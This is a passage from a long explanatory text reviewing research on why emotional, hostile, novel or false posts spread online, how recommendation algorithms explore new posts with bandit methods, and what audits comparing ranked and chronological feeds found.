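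The increase compounds with each word, so three such words would go with 73% more retweets. This is only an indirect test of arousal, because the word list includes both high-arousal words such as "kill" and calmer ones such as "compassion".

Burton, Cruz and Hahn (2021), in *Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks*, reproduced the result in the original data and then looked for it in six other collections of tweets. They also tested a deliberately absurd alternative predictor, the number of times the letters X, Y and Z appeared in a tweet.

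| Tweets about | Retweets per moral-emotional word | Retweets per X, Y or Z |
| --- | --- | --- |
| COVID-19 | +15% | +8% |
| The Mueller report | +28% | +12% |
| #MeToo | no increase | +13% |
| The 2016 US election | no increase | +1% |
| The Women's March | no increase | no increase |
| The Brexit result | no increase | no increase |

Moral-emotional words predicted more sharing in two of the six collections, and the three letters did so in four. For the two collections where the words predicted more sharing, Burton and colleagues also had the data to control for factors such as the author's number of followers and whether the tweet had a link or a picture. With those controls, the words still predicted more sharing of tweets about the Mueller report, but not of tweets about COVID-19. The letters were a better predictor than the words in five of the six collections.

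The critics' point was that almost anything can correlate with sharing in a very large and noisy set of tweets, even something as irrelevant as the number of Zs in a message. Researchers also have to make many debatable choices about which tweets to exclude and what to control for. Burton and colleagues ran dozens of defensible versions of the analysis on their three largest collections of tweets. Depending on the version, moral-emotional words were associated with more sharing, less sharing or no difference.

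The main reply is a meta-analysis, *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks* (Brady, Rathje and colleagues, 2025). It was first released as a preprint in April 2021, as Hendrix (2021) reported in *Psychologists observe moral contagion on Facebook & Twitter*, and appeared in a journal in 2025. The preprint pooled 27 studies from five laboratories, with 4.8 million observations. On average, each moral-emotional word was associated with 12% more sharing, with a margin of error from 6% to 19%. The researchers also repeated the original study on 849,266 new observations, using a method they had registered in advance, and found an effect of 15%.

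This answers part of the criticism, because registering the method removes most of the freedom to choose a flattering analysis, and an average over 27 studies is unlikely to be a fluke. But pooling correlations doesn't establish cause. If passionate authors both use more moral language and have more devoted followers, every study will contain the same bias, and so will the average. The 12% is best read as a fairly dependable average for political posts, and particular topics can differ from it widely.

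The topic seems to matter. *The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events*, a study of Chinese social media, found that moral-emotional wording spread widely when people blamed individuals for a problem, but that this effect weakened or reversed when the issue was how institutions govern.

*Revisiting Moral Contagion Theory in Social Media Data* (Cheng, Rice and colleagues, 2025), a work in progress, used a newer approach in which a language model judges each post, instead of counting words. It found a significant effect in seven of the nine disputed collections. Some estimates were very large. For COVID-19, the language model gave a 235% increase in retweets, compared with 15% for the dictionary method. Yet the model's labels matched human judgements on 72% of test tweets, compared with 68% to 70% for the dictionaries, and such a small gain in accuracy could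 hardly explain so large a difference. The model was also judging whether a post had a moral framing, which is not the same as containing moral-emotional words, so the result supports a broader claim than the one Burton and colleagues challenged.

### Posts about the other side

Much moral language online is about political opponents, so people might be reacting to the opponents themselves. In *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021) examined 2,730,215 Facebook posts and tweets by US news outlets and members of Congress. They counted emotional words and words that referred to either political side, including politicians' names and labels such as "leftist" or "Republican".

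| Each additional word | Average change in shares |
| --- | --- |
| About the other side | +67% |
| Negative | +14% |
| Moral-emotional | +10% |
| About the author's own side | +5%, not reliably different from zero |
| Positive | −5% |

Naming the other side had a larger effect for politicians, at 99% per word, than for news outlets, at 41%. Angry reactions more than doubled on average with each such word, and comments and "haha" reactions also increased.

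When Rathje and colleagues dropped all the names of opponents and counted only the labels, each label was still associated with 91% more shares. They ran this test because a post can name an opponent without attacking them, and the names might simply mark the biggest news. For example, one of the most shared posts from liberal outlets just announced that President Trump had been impeached, and it counts as a post about the other side. Words about one's own side had no reliable effect, so being about party politics doesn't by itself explain the extra shares.

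These figures reflect the platforms' ranking as well as people's behaviour. Both platforms were already ordering feeds by predicted engagement, and for most of the period Facebook gave an angry reaction several times the weight of a like. A post that annoyed its first viewers could therefore collect more shares simply because the ranking showed it to more people. The study is also correlational and covers a few unusually polarised years in one country.

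### The headline tests

In October 2026, Lagidze's article *If you think anger is what keeps us going back to outlets* described 22,743 experiments that seem to contradict the usual story about anger. The article draws on *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023). Upworthy, a website famous for clickbait, ran the experiments between 2013 and 2015 by showing randomly chosen visitors different headlines for the same story and counting the clicks.

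After removing tests in which the headline didn't vary, Robertson and colleagues had 12,448 experiments with 53,699 headlines, 205 million showings and 2.8 million clicks. They had registered their predictions before seeing these data. In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each negative word raised the click rate by 2.3% and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%. These are relative changes, so at the average click rate of 1.39%, one negative word would add about three clicks per 10,000 showings.

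The results for individual emotions were less expected. A one-standard-deviation increase in sadness words raised the odds of a click by 0.7%, while the same increase in fear words lowered them by 0.7% and in joy words by 0.9%. Anger words had no measurable effect, but the test was too imprecise to rule one out.

The table compares these results with those for the e-mailed articles, and with what one would expect if only arousal or only negativity mattered. A dash means the study has no result for that emotion.

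| Emotion | If arousal matters | If negativity matters | New York Times e-mails | Upworthy clicks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anger | more | more | more | no clear effect |
| Fear or anxiety | more | more | more | fewer |
| Sadness | fewer | more | fewer | more |
| Awe | more | fewer | more | – |
| Joy | more, if it excites | fewer | – | fewer |

The Upworthy results don't fit an arousal account. Sadness and fear had the opposite of the effects it predicts, and anger had no detectable effect. An account based on negativity fits better, since it matches the effects of sadness and joy, but it doesn't match the effect of fear.

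Angry stories may still attract readers despite these results, because the experiments only compared differently worded headlines for the same story. A report of a cruel landlord may anger people whether or not the headline contains the word "furious". Berger and Milkman's raters judged whole articles, which is closer to what the arousal account is about. Robertson and colleagues also counted words without measuring how anyone felt, but Rathje and colleagues found that the emotional words in a Facebook post were only weakly related to the emotional reactions it got.

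The Upworthy data contain a hint of this. When Robertson and colleagues looked at blends of two basic emotions, the blend they labelled outrage was associated with more clicks. They tried 24 blends without having predicted the results, so this is at most a lead for further research.

### Arousal, negativity or conflict

Each explanation fits some of the evidence but not all of it. Arousal accounts for the e-mailed articles and the small experiments, negativity for most of the Upworthy results, and conflict for the political posts. Rathje and Van Bavel mapped the main studies of online sharing by how pleasant and how arousing the content was, and most fell in the corner for unpleasant, high-arousal content. They knew of no study in which calm, pleasant content spread best. But they chose the studies from those their review cites, and the map can't distinguish between the explanations because,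 as they point out, moral outrage is negative, high in arousal, hostile and often about an opposing group.

Positive content did better among New York Times articles, science stories and tweets about archaeology, none of which is mainly about party politics, so sharing doesn't generally require negativity. It doesn't require group conflict either, because people wanted to share the stories about the smashed guitars and the rabbi who promoted pork, and neither involved a political party. In politics, though, conflict probably explains much of the sharing, and it may do so by raising arousal. Posts about opponents drew anger and mocking laughter, which are both high-arousal responses.

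A direct test would need posts about opponents that leave readers calm, and posts that mention no opponent but infuriate readers as much as other posts about opponents do. None of these studies made that comparison. The arousal account therefore reasonably explains why some emotional stories spread and others don't, but it poorly predicts which words in a headline will bring clicks.

### Clicks, shares and replies

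The studies disagree partly because they measured different things. A click is private and comes before the person has read anything. Sharing is visible to others, so people also consider how it will make them look. Robertson and colleagues suggest that this is why anger and fear feature so strongly in studies of sharing but not in theirs.

Moral language is the clearest case of wording that affects sharing and clicking differently. Political posts with more moral language were shared more, but in the Upworthy tests a one-standard-deviation increase in moral words lowered the odds of a click by about 2.4%, a larger effect than that of negative words. Someone might share a post about injustice to show where they stand without particularly wanting to open another article about it.

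What people share also depends on their audience. New York Times readers mostly sent articles to friends and relatives, often one or two at a time, and readily sent useful ones. Bloggers, who write for the public, were if anything less likely to mention a useful article, though they were also drawn to articles that provoke anger. Political posts reach an audience on the author's side, which gives people a reason to be seen attacking the other side.

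The evidence on replies is weaker. Rathje and colleagues found that words about the other side strongly predicted the number of comments, but they didn't separate friendly comments from hostile ones.

Lagidze's article goes beyond its evidence in suggesting that the opposing side keeps people returning to outlets that make them furious. The Upworthy experiments measured clicks and the study of political posts measured public reactions, but neither tracked whether individual readers came back.

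The emotions a feed favours will therefore depend on its value model. A model that gives large weights to replies and reposts, as X's does, should favour hostile political posts more than one that predicts only clicks.

### Outrage and false news

If people share partly to take a stand, the accuracy of a story may matter less to them. McLoughlin, Brady and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Misinformation exploits outrage to spread online*, using 1,063,298 Facebook links, 44,529 tweets and two experiments. They defined outrage as a mixture of anger and disgust at a perceived moral wrong. They measured it by angry reactions on Facebook, and on Twitter by software that looked for outrage in the replies. They classified links as misinformation or trustworthy news by the website's reputation, so some accurate articles from poor sources will have been counted as misinformation.

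Links to unreliable sources drew more outrage in all eight sets of data. On Twitter, the odds that responses to a tweet contained outrage were on average 1.86 times as high when the tweet linked to such a source. The difference remained when McLoughlin and colleagues compared links posted by the same users, which makes it less likely that angrier audiences alone explain it.

Outrage was also associated with far more sharing of both trustworthy and untrustworthy links. The Twitter figures probably exaggerate the effect of outrage on sharing, because a widely shared tweet gets more replies and so is more likely to get an angry one. This would produce a correlation even if outrage caused no sharing.

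The experiments avoid that problem. In one, 730 Americans said how likely they were to share each of 20 headlines that fact-checkers had rated true or false. They were more willing to share headlines that provoked more outrage, and this held equally for true and false headlines. In the other, 745 people judged whether the headlines were accurate. Outrage made no significant difference to how well they told true from false, though the margin of error was wide. The researchers used real headlines instead of writing matched pairs, so the more outrageous ones may have differed from the rest in other ways, such as topic.

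So outrage seems to help falsehoods spread because unreliable sources produce more of it, not because it affects falsehoods differently. On Facebook, links with more angry reactions were also shared more by people who hadn't clicked on them, but the same was true of links with more of any other emotional reaction. McLoughlin and colleagues take this to mean that emotion in general, not outrage in particular, makes people less concerned with accuracy when they share.

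### Content near the limit of the rules

Facebook's own research points to a similar pattern well beyond news. In *A Blueprint for Content Governance and Enforcement*, the company's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg (2018), wrote that people engage more with posts near the limit of the rules, even posts they dislike. He said this was true of almost every category of content, including photographs just short of nudity and offensive posts that fell just outside the definition of hate speech.

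According to Zuckerberg, posts get more engagement as they get closer to breaking the rules, "no matter where we draw the lines for what is allowed". This is probably because engagement keeps rising as posts get more provocative. Suppose posts are rated from 0 to 10 for how provocative they are, and the rules ban everything above 8. Posts just under 8 then get the most reactions. If the company lowers the limit to 6, posts just under 6 become the most engaging. Zuckerberg concluded that stricter rules wouldn't remove the incentive to provoke, and that Facebook should instead show posts to fewer people as they approached the limit.

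The note gives no figures for how steeply engagement rises, and nobody outside the company could check the research. But Zuckerberg had little reason to invent a finding that reflected badly on a feed ranked by engagement. Cunningham and colleagues cite another internal Facebook analysis, from 2020, in which users rated the posts with the very widest reach as "bad for the world" more often than average. Because ranking helps determine reach, that analysis is weaker evidence of what people do unprompted.

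Surveys also find a gap between what spreads and what people want to spread, which Rathje and Van Bavel call "the paradox of virality". In a representative survey of 511 Americans, people recognised that divisive and negative posts go viral but thought that accurate, positive and nuanced posts should. They may have said this because it sounds respectable, but people may also look at things they would rather not see, as drivers slow down to look at a crash.

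Alternatively, the people who share may not be the people who object. Rathje and Van Bavel cite an estimate that 0.1% of Twitter users shared about 80% of the misinformation there. They also describe a study in which hostile tweets got more likes than others but fewer likes per retweet. When people judged the tweets, they tended to disapprove of those with fewer likes per retweet. Suppose a hostile tweet gets 300 likes and 150 retweets, and a friendly one gets 200 likes and 40 retweets. The hostile tweet has more of both, but only two likes per retweet, compared with five for the friendly one. A formula that adds up likes and retweets ranks the hostile tweet higher.

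## How novelty gains from both human curiosity and machine exploration

New York Times readers also e-mailed surprising articles more than other articles, though surprise had less than half the effect of anger. Surprise is only one kind of novelty. A post can also be new because it went up recently, or because the platform has shown it to few people so far.

A post can be recent, rarely shown or surprising without being all three. A ten-year-old lecture with 40 views is rarely shown but not recent. A stale joke posted a minute ago is recent and rarely shown but surprises nobody. A hoax that a million people have seen can still surprise someone who hasn't. Surprising posts gain from people's curiosity, recent posts mostly from the ranking formula, and rarely shown posts from the learning algorithm's exploration. A feed could therefore be full of recent and rarely shown posts even if nobody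 preferred them.

### Surprise and false news

The best-known evidence on surprise comes from *The spread of true and false news online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, 2018), which traced about 126,000 rumour cascades on Twitter from 2006 to 2017. A cascade is an unbroken chain of retweets from one original tweet. About 3 million people tweeted these rumours more than 4.5 million times. The researchers looked for replies that linked to any of six fact-checking sites, then found the tweet each reply answered and collected that tweet's retweets. The six organisations agreed on the verdicts in 95% to 98% of cases.

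False stories spread faster and further than true ones. True stories took about six times as long to reach 1,500 people. True stories rarely reached more than 1,000 people, while the top 1% of false cascades routinely reached between 1,000 and 100,000. Falsehoods were 70% more likely to be retweeted, even after controlling for the original author's followers, activity, account age and verified status. Automated accounts didn't explain the gap, because they sped up true and false stories about equally.

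Vosoughi and colleagues then tested whether false stories were more novel. They took about 5,000 users who had retweeted rumours and sampled the tweets those users had been able to see in the previous 60 days. Software described each tweet as a mixture of 200 topics, and the researchers measured how far each rumour's mixture was from that of the earlier tweets. One of their three measures was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which in its usual form is

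D = sum over topics of p × ln(p/q)

Here p is a topic's share of the new tweet and q is its share of the earlier ones. Suppose there are only two topics, and Ana's recent feed was 90% sport and 10% politics. A tweet that is 80% sport has a D of 0.04, while one that is 90% politics has a D of 1.76.

False rumours were more novel on all three measures. On one, the two distributions differed by up to 0.457, which means that the share of rumours above some level of novelty was about 46 percentage points higher for false rumours than for true ones. Replies to false rumours also expressed more surprise and disgust, while replies to true ones expressed more sadness, anticipation, joy and trust.

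This is good evidence that the false rumours people passed on were newer to them than the true ones, but weaker evidence that novelty made people pass them on, which Vosoughi and colleagues don't claim. The novelty test compared retweeted rumours only with one another, not with tweets people had seen and ignored. It also measured novelty as a change of topic, so a dull tweet about an unfamiliar subject would count as novel, while a shocking claim about a familiar one might not. The surprise people expressed in their replies partly makes up for this.

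Emotion is a rival to novelty as an explanation for why true and false rumours spread differently. Pröllochs, Bär and Feuerriegel (2021) examined 126,301 fact-checked cascades in *Emotions explain differences in the diffusion of true vs. false social media rumors* and found that emotional wording helped to explain the difference. A surprising false rumour is often also disgusting, so it is hard to tell how much of its spread is due to surprise and how much to disgust.

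The sample also leaves out true stories that nobody disputed, because fact-checkers choose claims that somebody doubts. To check for this bias, the researchers had three students judge 13,240 cascades that no fact-checker had covered, and found nearly the same pattern. But those cascades were also rumours, picked out by an algorithm, so the study doesn't establish that falsehoods spread faster than ordinary news. Comparing single cascades may also understate how widely true stories spread. True rumours were more likely than false ones to have over 1,000 separate cascades, as happens when many people tweet a story independently. An earlier study of about 4,000 rumours on Facebook, which Vosoughi and colleagues cite, found more shares per rumour for true stories than for false ones.

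Twitter's feed was still chronological for most of this period, so people spread these rumours without help from an engagement formula. A model that later learns from the same kind of behaviour will predict more retweets for surprising posts, whether or not they are true.

*Social status and novelty drove the spread of online information*, a study of tweets from the early months of COVID-19, found a U-shaped relationship between novelty and sharing. Very novel tweets spread the most, familiar ones spread less, and those of average novelty spread the least. People also engaged more with novel information when health experts shared it.

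### Recent posts and retrained models

A formula can favour recent posts whether or not they surprise anyone. Facebook's early ranking formula did this with its time-decay term. A simple version of such a term halves a post's score every h hours:

adjusted score = score × (1/2)^(age/h)

If h is 6, a 12-hour-old post keeps a quarter of its score, so it has to be four times as engaging as a brand-new post to tie with it.

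Platforms can also set an age limit on posts. X's August code drops posts more than 48 hours old before it ranks the rest, according to Antipov. JOPR found different limits for different sources of posts and considers a single 48-hour rule too broad a description.

Whether such limits suit viewers depends on how fast people lose interest, which differs between sharing and clicking. In the month of Twitter links to news outlets described earlier, people did almost all their sharing within hours but were still clicking in the second week. A 48-hour limit would have cut off those late readers while losing very few shares. A company that based its decay rate on shares would therefore bury articles that people still wanted to open. Even the clicks may understate how long interest lasts, because older tweets are harder to find in a chronological feed.

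An age limit also applies only to the post, so anyone can repost an old rumour with a new date. *Large-scale analysis of fact-checked stories on Twitter reveals graded effects of ambiguity* reports that ambiguity and falsehood both affect how stories reappear.

Frequent retraining also helps recent posts. A model last trained yesterday has no data on how people react to a post from this morning, so it has to rely on features such as the post's author and subject. If the model updates within minutes, the first reactions can change the post's ranking the same day. According to *Next-User Retrieval* (2025), TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, continuously trains a model for its Chinese video app Douyin on hundreds of billions of examples a day. Training this often helps a good new video find an audience sooner, but it also lets a few lucky early reactions raise a post's exposure sooner.

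### An optimistic score for little-shown posts

One family of bandit algorithms gives every post the benefit of the doubt. A standard rule of this kind scores a post as

score = average + √(2 ln t / n)

where the average is the post's reaction rate so far, n is the number of times the platform has shown it, and t is the number of showings of all posts together. The square root is a bonus for uncertainty. It is roughly the amount by which the true rate could exceed the average, so statisticians call the score an upper confidence bound.

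Here is the rule applied to two posts when t is 10,100.

| | Old post | New post |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Showings | 10,000 | 100 |
| Average reaction rate | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Bonus | 0.043 | 0.429 |
| Score | 0.103 | 0.469 |

The new post has a worse record than the old one but more than four times the score. Each time the platform shows it, n rises and the bonus shrinks. If its rate stays at 4%, the platform will keep showing it until it reaches about 4,700 showings. Those 4,600 extra showings will produce roughly 92 fewer reactions than showing the old post instead. When a post isn't shown, the logarithm makes its bonus grow again, but very slowly. If the new post stayed at 100 showings while t rose to a million, its bonus would rise only from 0.43 to 0.53.

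The bonus is so large because the rule allows for rates anywhere between 0 and 1, but most posts get reactions from only a few per cent of viewers. A company can make the bonus smaller. If it is cut to a tenth, the new post still wins at first, by 0.083 to 0.064, but it loses its place after about 210 more showings, which lose the company about four reactions. If the new post's true rate were 8%, those showings would bring about 17 reactions, enough to lift its average above the old post's.

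### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling replaces the fixed bonus with a random draw from each post's plausible reaction rates, then picks the post with the highest draw. Spotify's podcast method works in much the same way.

A Google system uses this method, as Wang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Fresh Content Needs More Attention*, explain:

rate ~ Beta(α + x, β + n − x)

Beta is a family of distributions for numbers between 0 and 1, n is the number of showings, and x is the number of successes. The constants α and β describe the expected success rate of a new item before any data is collected, and they act like α imaginary successes and β imaginary failures.

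With α = 5 and β = 95, the platform expects a rate of about 5%. For the two posts above, the old post's draws average about 6.0%, with a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points, and the new post's average 4.5%, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The new post therefore has the higher draw about 15% of the time, whereas the full confidence-bound rule would show it every time.

### Exploration on real platforms

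Wang and colleagues tested their system on an unnamed platform with billions of users. They reserved one place in the feed for recent items with few positive interactions. For each viewer, one model picks 50 such items by their content, Thompson sampling cuts these to ten, and the platform's main ranking model chooses one. A success is a click followed by at least ten seconds of viewing. After a set number of views, an item leaves the reserved place and competes in the ordinary feed.

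An ordinary experiment would have missed part of the effect because both groups would have shared the same videos, so a video that gained an audience in the test group could have spread to the comparison group. The researchers therefore divided the videos as well as the viewers, and each group saw only its own set of videos. After a month, the group with the reserved place differed from the other as follows.

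| Measure | Change |
| --- | --- |
| Items with more than 1,000 showings a day | up 7.2% |
| Positive interactions with fresh items | up 2.52% |
| Viewing time on small providers' items | up 5.5% |
| Total viewing time | down 0.12% |

More items also did well in the ordinary feed after leaving the reserved place, so the early showings had lasting effects. Providers uploaded more, and the increase was still growing when the month ended. In a launch test based only on total viewing time, the change would have counted as a slight loss. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (2023) argues that exploration can be worth such a loss because viewers benefit later from having more items to discover.

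*Online Matching* (2023) describes a bandit system on one of YouTube's main recommendation surfaces. To find good fresh videos, the system first uses past data to narrow the choice, so it needs to experiment on only a small part of the traffic. *AdaF^2M^2* (2025) reports that a change to the model that recommends new items in ByteDance's music app gave those items more showings, likes and completed plays.

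X's lift for one little-seen post is smaller in scale. Besides the limits of 1,000 views and 1,000 followers, Antipov found a maximum post age of 24 hours and some settings that vary between experimental groups. The optional bandit that JOPR found switched off would choose the post by drawing from a distribution of like rates, as in Thompson sampling. Mick reports that by early December the follower limit had risen to 50,000, the window had shrunk to a post's first two hours or first 200 views, and early likes decided which post X tried.

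Random draws don't always help. *Let's Get It Started* (2024) describes how the music service Deezer tested recommendations of new albums between March and May 2023. Replacing editors' choices with a personalised model tripled the number of new albums that Deezer showed each week and raised the number that people clicked on by half. Adding random draws through Thompson sampling brought no further gain in clicks or exposure. The researchers suggest that albums everyone expected to see already held the best places, and that new releases replaced one another so quickly that the algorithm may have had too little time to learn about them.

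Outsiders can't easily tell how much a feed explores. *TikTok and the Art of Personalization* (2024) compared real users' feeds with shuffled ones and estimated that 30% to 50% of a user's first thousand videos drew on interests the user had already shown. The remaining videos aren't necessarily experiments, since some could be popular with everyone.

### How uncertainty can count against a post

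Some learning algorithms have the opposite bias. ε-greedy, a common and simple one, usually chooses the option with the best average result so far, but with a small probability ε it chooses at random. *Risk Preferences of Learning Algorithms* (Haupt and Narayanan, 2022) shows that ε-greedy comes to avoid options whose results vary a lot.

In Haupt and Narayanan's example, lever A always pays 0 and lever B pays 1 or −1 with equal probability, so both average 0. Suppose ε is 0.1 and the first pull of B pays 1. B now has the better observed average, so the algorithm pulls it in 95% of rounds and soon corrects the overestimate. If the first pull pays −1 instead, the algorithm pulls B only when it picks it at random, in 5% of rounds. It then gathers new evidence about B 19 times more slowly, so the underestimate lasts much longer. Haupt and Narayanan prove that, over time, the probability of choosing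 the safe lever, A, approaches 1.

The proof assumes that ε shrinks towards zero slowly enough that exploration never stops. It also assumes that one option has a fixed payoff, that no other option has a higher average, and that the other payoffs are symmetrical. No real post has a fixed payoff. In simulations without a fixed-payoff option, the algorithm still favoured the less variable option, though not every time. The bias also lasted a long time in a simulation where the risky option was better, with payoffs spread evenly between −1 and 1.2.

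If a platform counts only likes, two posts with the same like rate p have the same variance, p(1 − p), so neither is riskier. The problem can arise when reactions have different weights. With X's August weights, a post that 10% of viewers like and a post that 1% reply to both earn an average of 0.05 points per showing, but the standard deviation is 0.15 points for the first and 0.50 for the second. An ε-greedy algorithm that learned from these points would tend to favour the first post. X's ranking model doesn't learn this way, but the example shows that a learning algorithm can work against provocative posts even when the value model gives replies a large weight.

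The same bias could hurt posts that deserve an audience. Haupt and Narayanan worry that it would suppress content with more variable results, which they expect to come mostly from outside the mainstream. Over time, a platform's recommendations could become more alike without anyone intending it.

They offer two corrections. One divides each payoff by the square root of the probability of choosing that option, which gives more weight to results from options that the algorithm was unlikely to choose. A payoff of 1 counts as about 4.5 if the option had a 5% chance of being chosen, and about 1.03 if it had a 95% chance. They prove that this works for a choice between two options, but it didn't work in a simulation with three. Dividing by the probability itself makes the payoff from the 5% option count as 20. In another simulation, this overcorrected and the algorithm favoured the risky option.

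The other correction is optimism, which works for any number of options. The algorithm adds ρ√(ln t / n) to each average, where ρ sets the size of the bonus. The earlier example used a ρ of √2. If ρ is large enough, the algorithm eventually chooses equally good options equally often. With a ρ of 0.02, the bonus was too small to cancel the bias. So optimism can remove a disadvantage that little-shown posts would otherwise have, without necessarily giving them a permanent advantage.

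### The luckiest of many posts

A platform that ranks posts by their average like rate so far can favour new ones by accident. Suppose there are 1,000 new posts with 100 showings each and 1,000 old posts with 10,000 showings each, and every post has a true like rate of 5%. The old posts' averages will all be close to 5%, with the highest at about 5.7%. The new posts' averages will vary much more. By chance, about 380 of them will have a rate of at least 6%, above the best old post, and the highest will reach about 13%. All 35 places in Ana's feed would go to new posts that are no better than the old ones.

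Just as many new posts will have had bad luck, but they end up at the bottom, where nobody sees them. A platform that picks the highest of many noisy estimates therefore tends to choose overestimated items, and the estimates are noisiest for the posts shown least. The window for X's December lift is short, so such luck can have a large effect. A post with a true like rate of 2% will get four likes on average from its first 200 views, with a typical error of about two likes.

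The usual remedy is to shrink each estimate towards the average for similar posts, by more when there is less evidence:

shrunken rate = (α + x) / (α + β + n)

This is the average of the Beta distribution in the Google system. With α = 5 and β = 95 as before, the estimated like rate for a new post with 10 likes from 100 showings falls from 10% to 7.5%. The estimate for an old post with 800 likes from 10,000 showings stays at almost 8.0%, so the old post now ranks higher.

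If α and β correctly describe how true rates vary, a post with a shrunken rate of 7.5% will on average have a true rate of 7.5%, even if the platform picked it because its estimate was the highest, so the effect disappears. If α and β imply rates that are too high, some of the effect remains. Wang and colleagues estimate α and β from fresh items that have had at least 100 showings. If the ordinary ranking gives early showings mainly to promising items, these estimates could overstate the rate of a typical upload.

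However, shrinking can prevent good new posts from being shown. A post that nobody has seen gets an estimate of 5%. If the platform already has plenty of posts estimated at 8% and always picks the highest estimate, it will never show the new post, even if its true rate is 12%. So a platform that shrinks its estimates also needs some exploration, such as the random draws in Thompson sampling.

For each rule, the table gives the chance that the platform next shows a new post instead of the old one, which has a rate of 6%. The new post has been shown 100 times and has either 4 or 8 likes.

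| Rule | New post has 4 likes | New post has 8 likes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Highest average | 0% | 100% |
| ε-greedy, with ε = 0.1 | 5% | 95% |
| Highest shrunken rate | 0% | 100% |
| Thompson sampling | about 15% | about 58% |
| Upper confidence bound | 100% | 100% |

Only the confidence-bound rule favours the new post regardless of how its first 100 viewers happen to react. Under the other rules, its chances depend heavily on those reactions. Uncertainty therefore favours new posts under only some designs, and a company could switch designs without changing the weights in its value model.

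### New creators and minority tastes

Exploration also helps people whose posts would otherwise stay unseen. A new creator has no past reactions for a model to learn from, and Wang and colleagues note that standard models tend to treat the few reactions to new items as noise. The reserved place increased viewing time for small providers and hardly changed total viewing time.

Viewers with unusual tastes can also benefit, but only if the platform tests new posts on people likely to enjoy them. Suppose 2% of viewers love videos about restoring old clocks, and 60% of them would like a new one. If nobody else likes it, 1.2% of all viewers would. A trial on 100 random viewers would produce about one like on average, with a 13% chance of including no clock enthusiasts at all. A rule that compares average like rates would probably drop the video. If the platform instead uses the video's content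 to choose 100 viewers, and a quarter of them are enthusiasts, it can expect 15 likes.

Kuaishou, a Chinese company with a short-video app called Kwai, has built a system around this kind of search. *Creator-Side Recommender System* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes how it starts from each new video and looks for suitable viewers, whereas an ordinary feed starts from a viewer and looks for videos. The system excludes viewers who are unlikely to open the app that day or who already have too many videos waiting. It is meant to keep creators active, and the company found that creators were more likely to post again when they received likes and comments.

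Creators can see likes and comments but not how long each person watched, so the system gives likes and comments more weight than the ordinary feed does and gives watch time less. This may encourage newcomers to keep posting, but it also makes the search for their audience depend more on visible reactions, which are often quick.

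## What ranking adds: audits and experiments on real feeds

Even an unranked feed can fill up with angry posts if its user follows angry people. Most of the studies of sharing described so far counted reactions without knowing what each person would have seen in a chronological feed, so they can't separate the effect of ranking from that of people's own choices. Some newer audits collect a ranked feed and a chronological feed for the same person at the same moment, which holds the person's interests, politics and followed accounts constant.

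### Two feeds for the same person

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, made this comparison with 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension covered the screen while it recorded the first ten tweets in each person's ranked feed. At the same time, the researchers fetched the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then went through all these tweets in random order. For each one, they described the tweet's author's emotions and their own, and said whether they wanted Twitter to show them similar tweets. If a tweet was political, they also judged its leaning and whether its author was hostile to the opposing side. The researchers had registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance.

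The table gives the difference between the ranked and chronological feeds, in standard deviations. A dash marks questions that applied only to political tweets.

| Outcome | All tweets | Political tweets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Partisanship | – | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the opposing side | – | +0.24 |
| Reader's view of the other side | – | −0.17 |
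| Reader's view of their own side | – | +0.08 |
| Reader wants tweets like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |

Authors in the ranked feed also expressed more sadness and anxiety, by a little over 0.2 standard deviations each. Readers felt slightly happier after seeing the ranked feed, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. The researchers had expected it to leave readers happier and less angry, because companies keep the designs that bring people back.

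Of the political tweets that the algorithm chose, 62% expressed anger and 46% expressed hostility to the opposing side, compared with 52% and 38% in the chronological feed. Ranking therefore raised the share of angry political tweets by about ten percentage points, but more than half were already angry without it.

The paired design is strong evidence that Twitter's selection of tweets caused the difference, but Twitter did more than reorder them. The chronological feed contained only tweets from accounts the person followed, while the ranked feed could also include tweets from strangers, which may explain some of the extra anger. Participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. Their politics could have influenced how they judged other people's anger, but the results were similar when the language model GPT-4 labelled the tweets.

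### What readers said they wanted

Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed. Yet participants only slightly preferred its tweets overall, and they liked its political tweets less than those in the chronological feed. The two-selves model predicts this gap between revealed and stated preferences, though the gap was clear only for political tweets. Participants may also have given answers that sounded respectable, and some may have tired of answering questions about twenty tweets.

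Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the roughly twenty tweets that each person had rated. They scored each tweet 1 if the person wanted to see tweets like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they didn't, and kept the ten with the highest scores. The tweets in this feed expressed more happiness and less anger than those chosen by Twitter's ranking, and were less partisan and less hostile.

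Ranking tweets by what readers said they wanted made the feed less partisan, but nearly all of that reduction came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Twitter's own algorithm had instead raised the other side's share of political tweets from 11% to 16%.

The audit of Facebook's News Feed described earlier found that people's stated preferences favoured their own race or religion less than the algorithm did, but favoured their own political group more. Favouring one's own side in politics may be more deliberate, in which case asking people to reflect wouldn't remove it.

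A small change to the third feed reduced the drawback. When tweets had the same score, the researchers put those without hostility first instead of ordering them at random. This cut hostility much further without showing people more of their own side. The result depends on a pool of only twenty tweets. Twitter's engagement model had picked about half of them, so the pool may have included few civil tweets from opponents.

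The trial also used people's actual answers, which a platform would have to predict. One platform reported a correlation of 0.2 between its predictions and real answers. At that accuracy, a feed ranked by predicted answers would achieve only about a fifth of the gain in how much people wanted the tweets.

### Posts that clash with people's values

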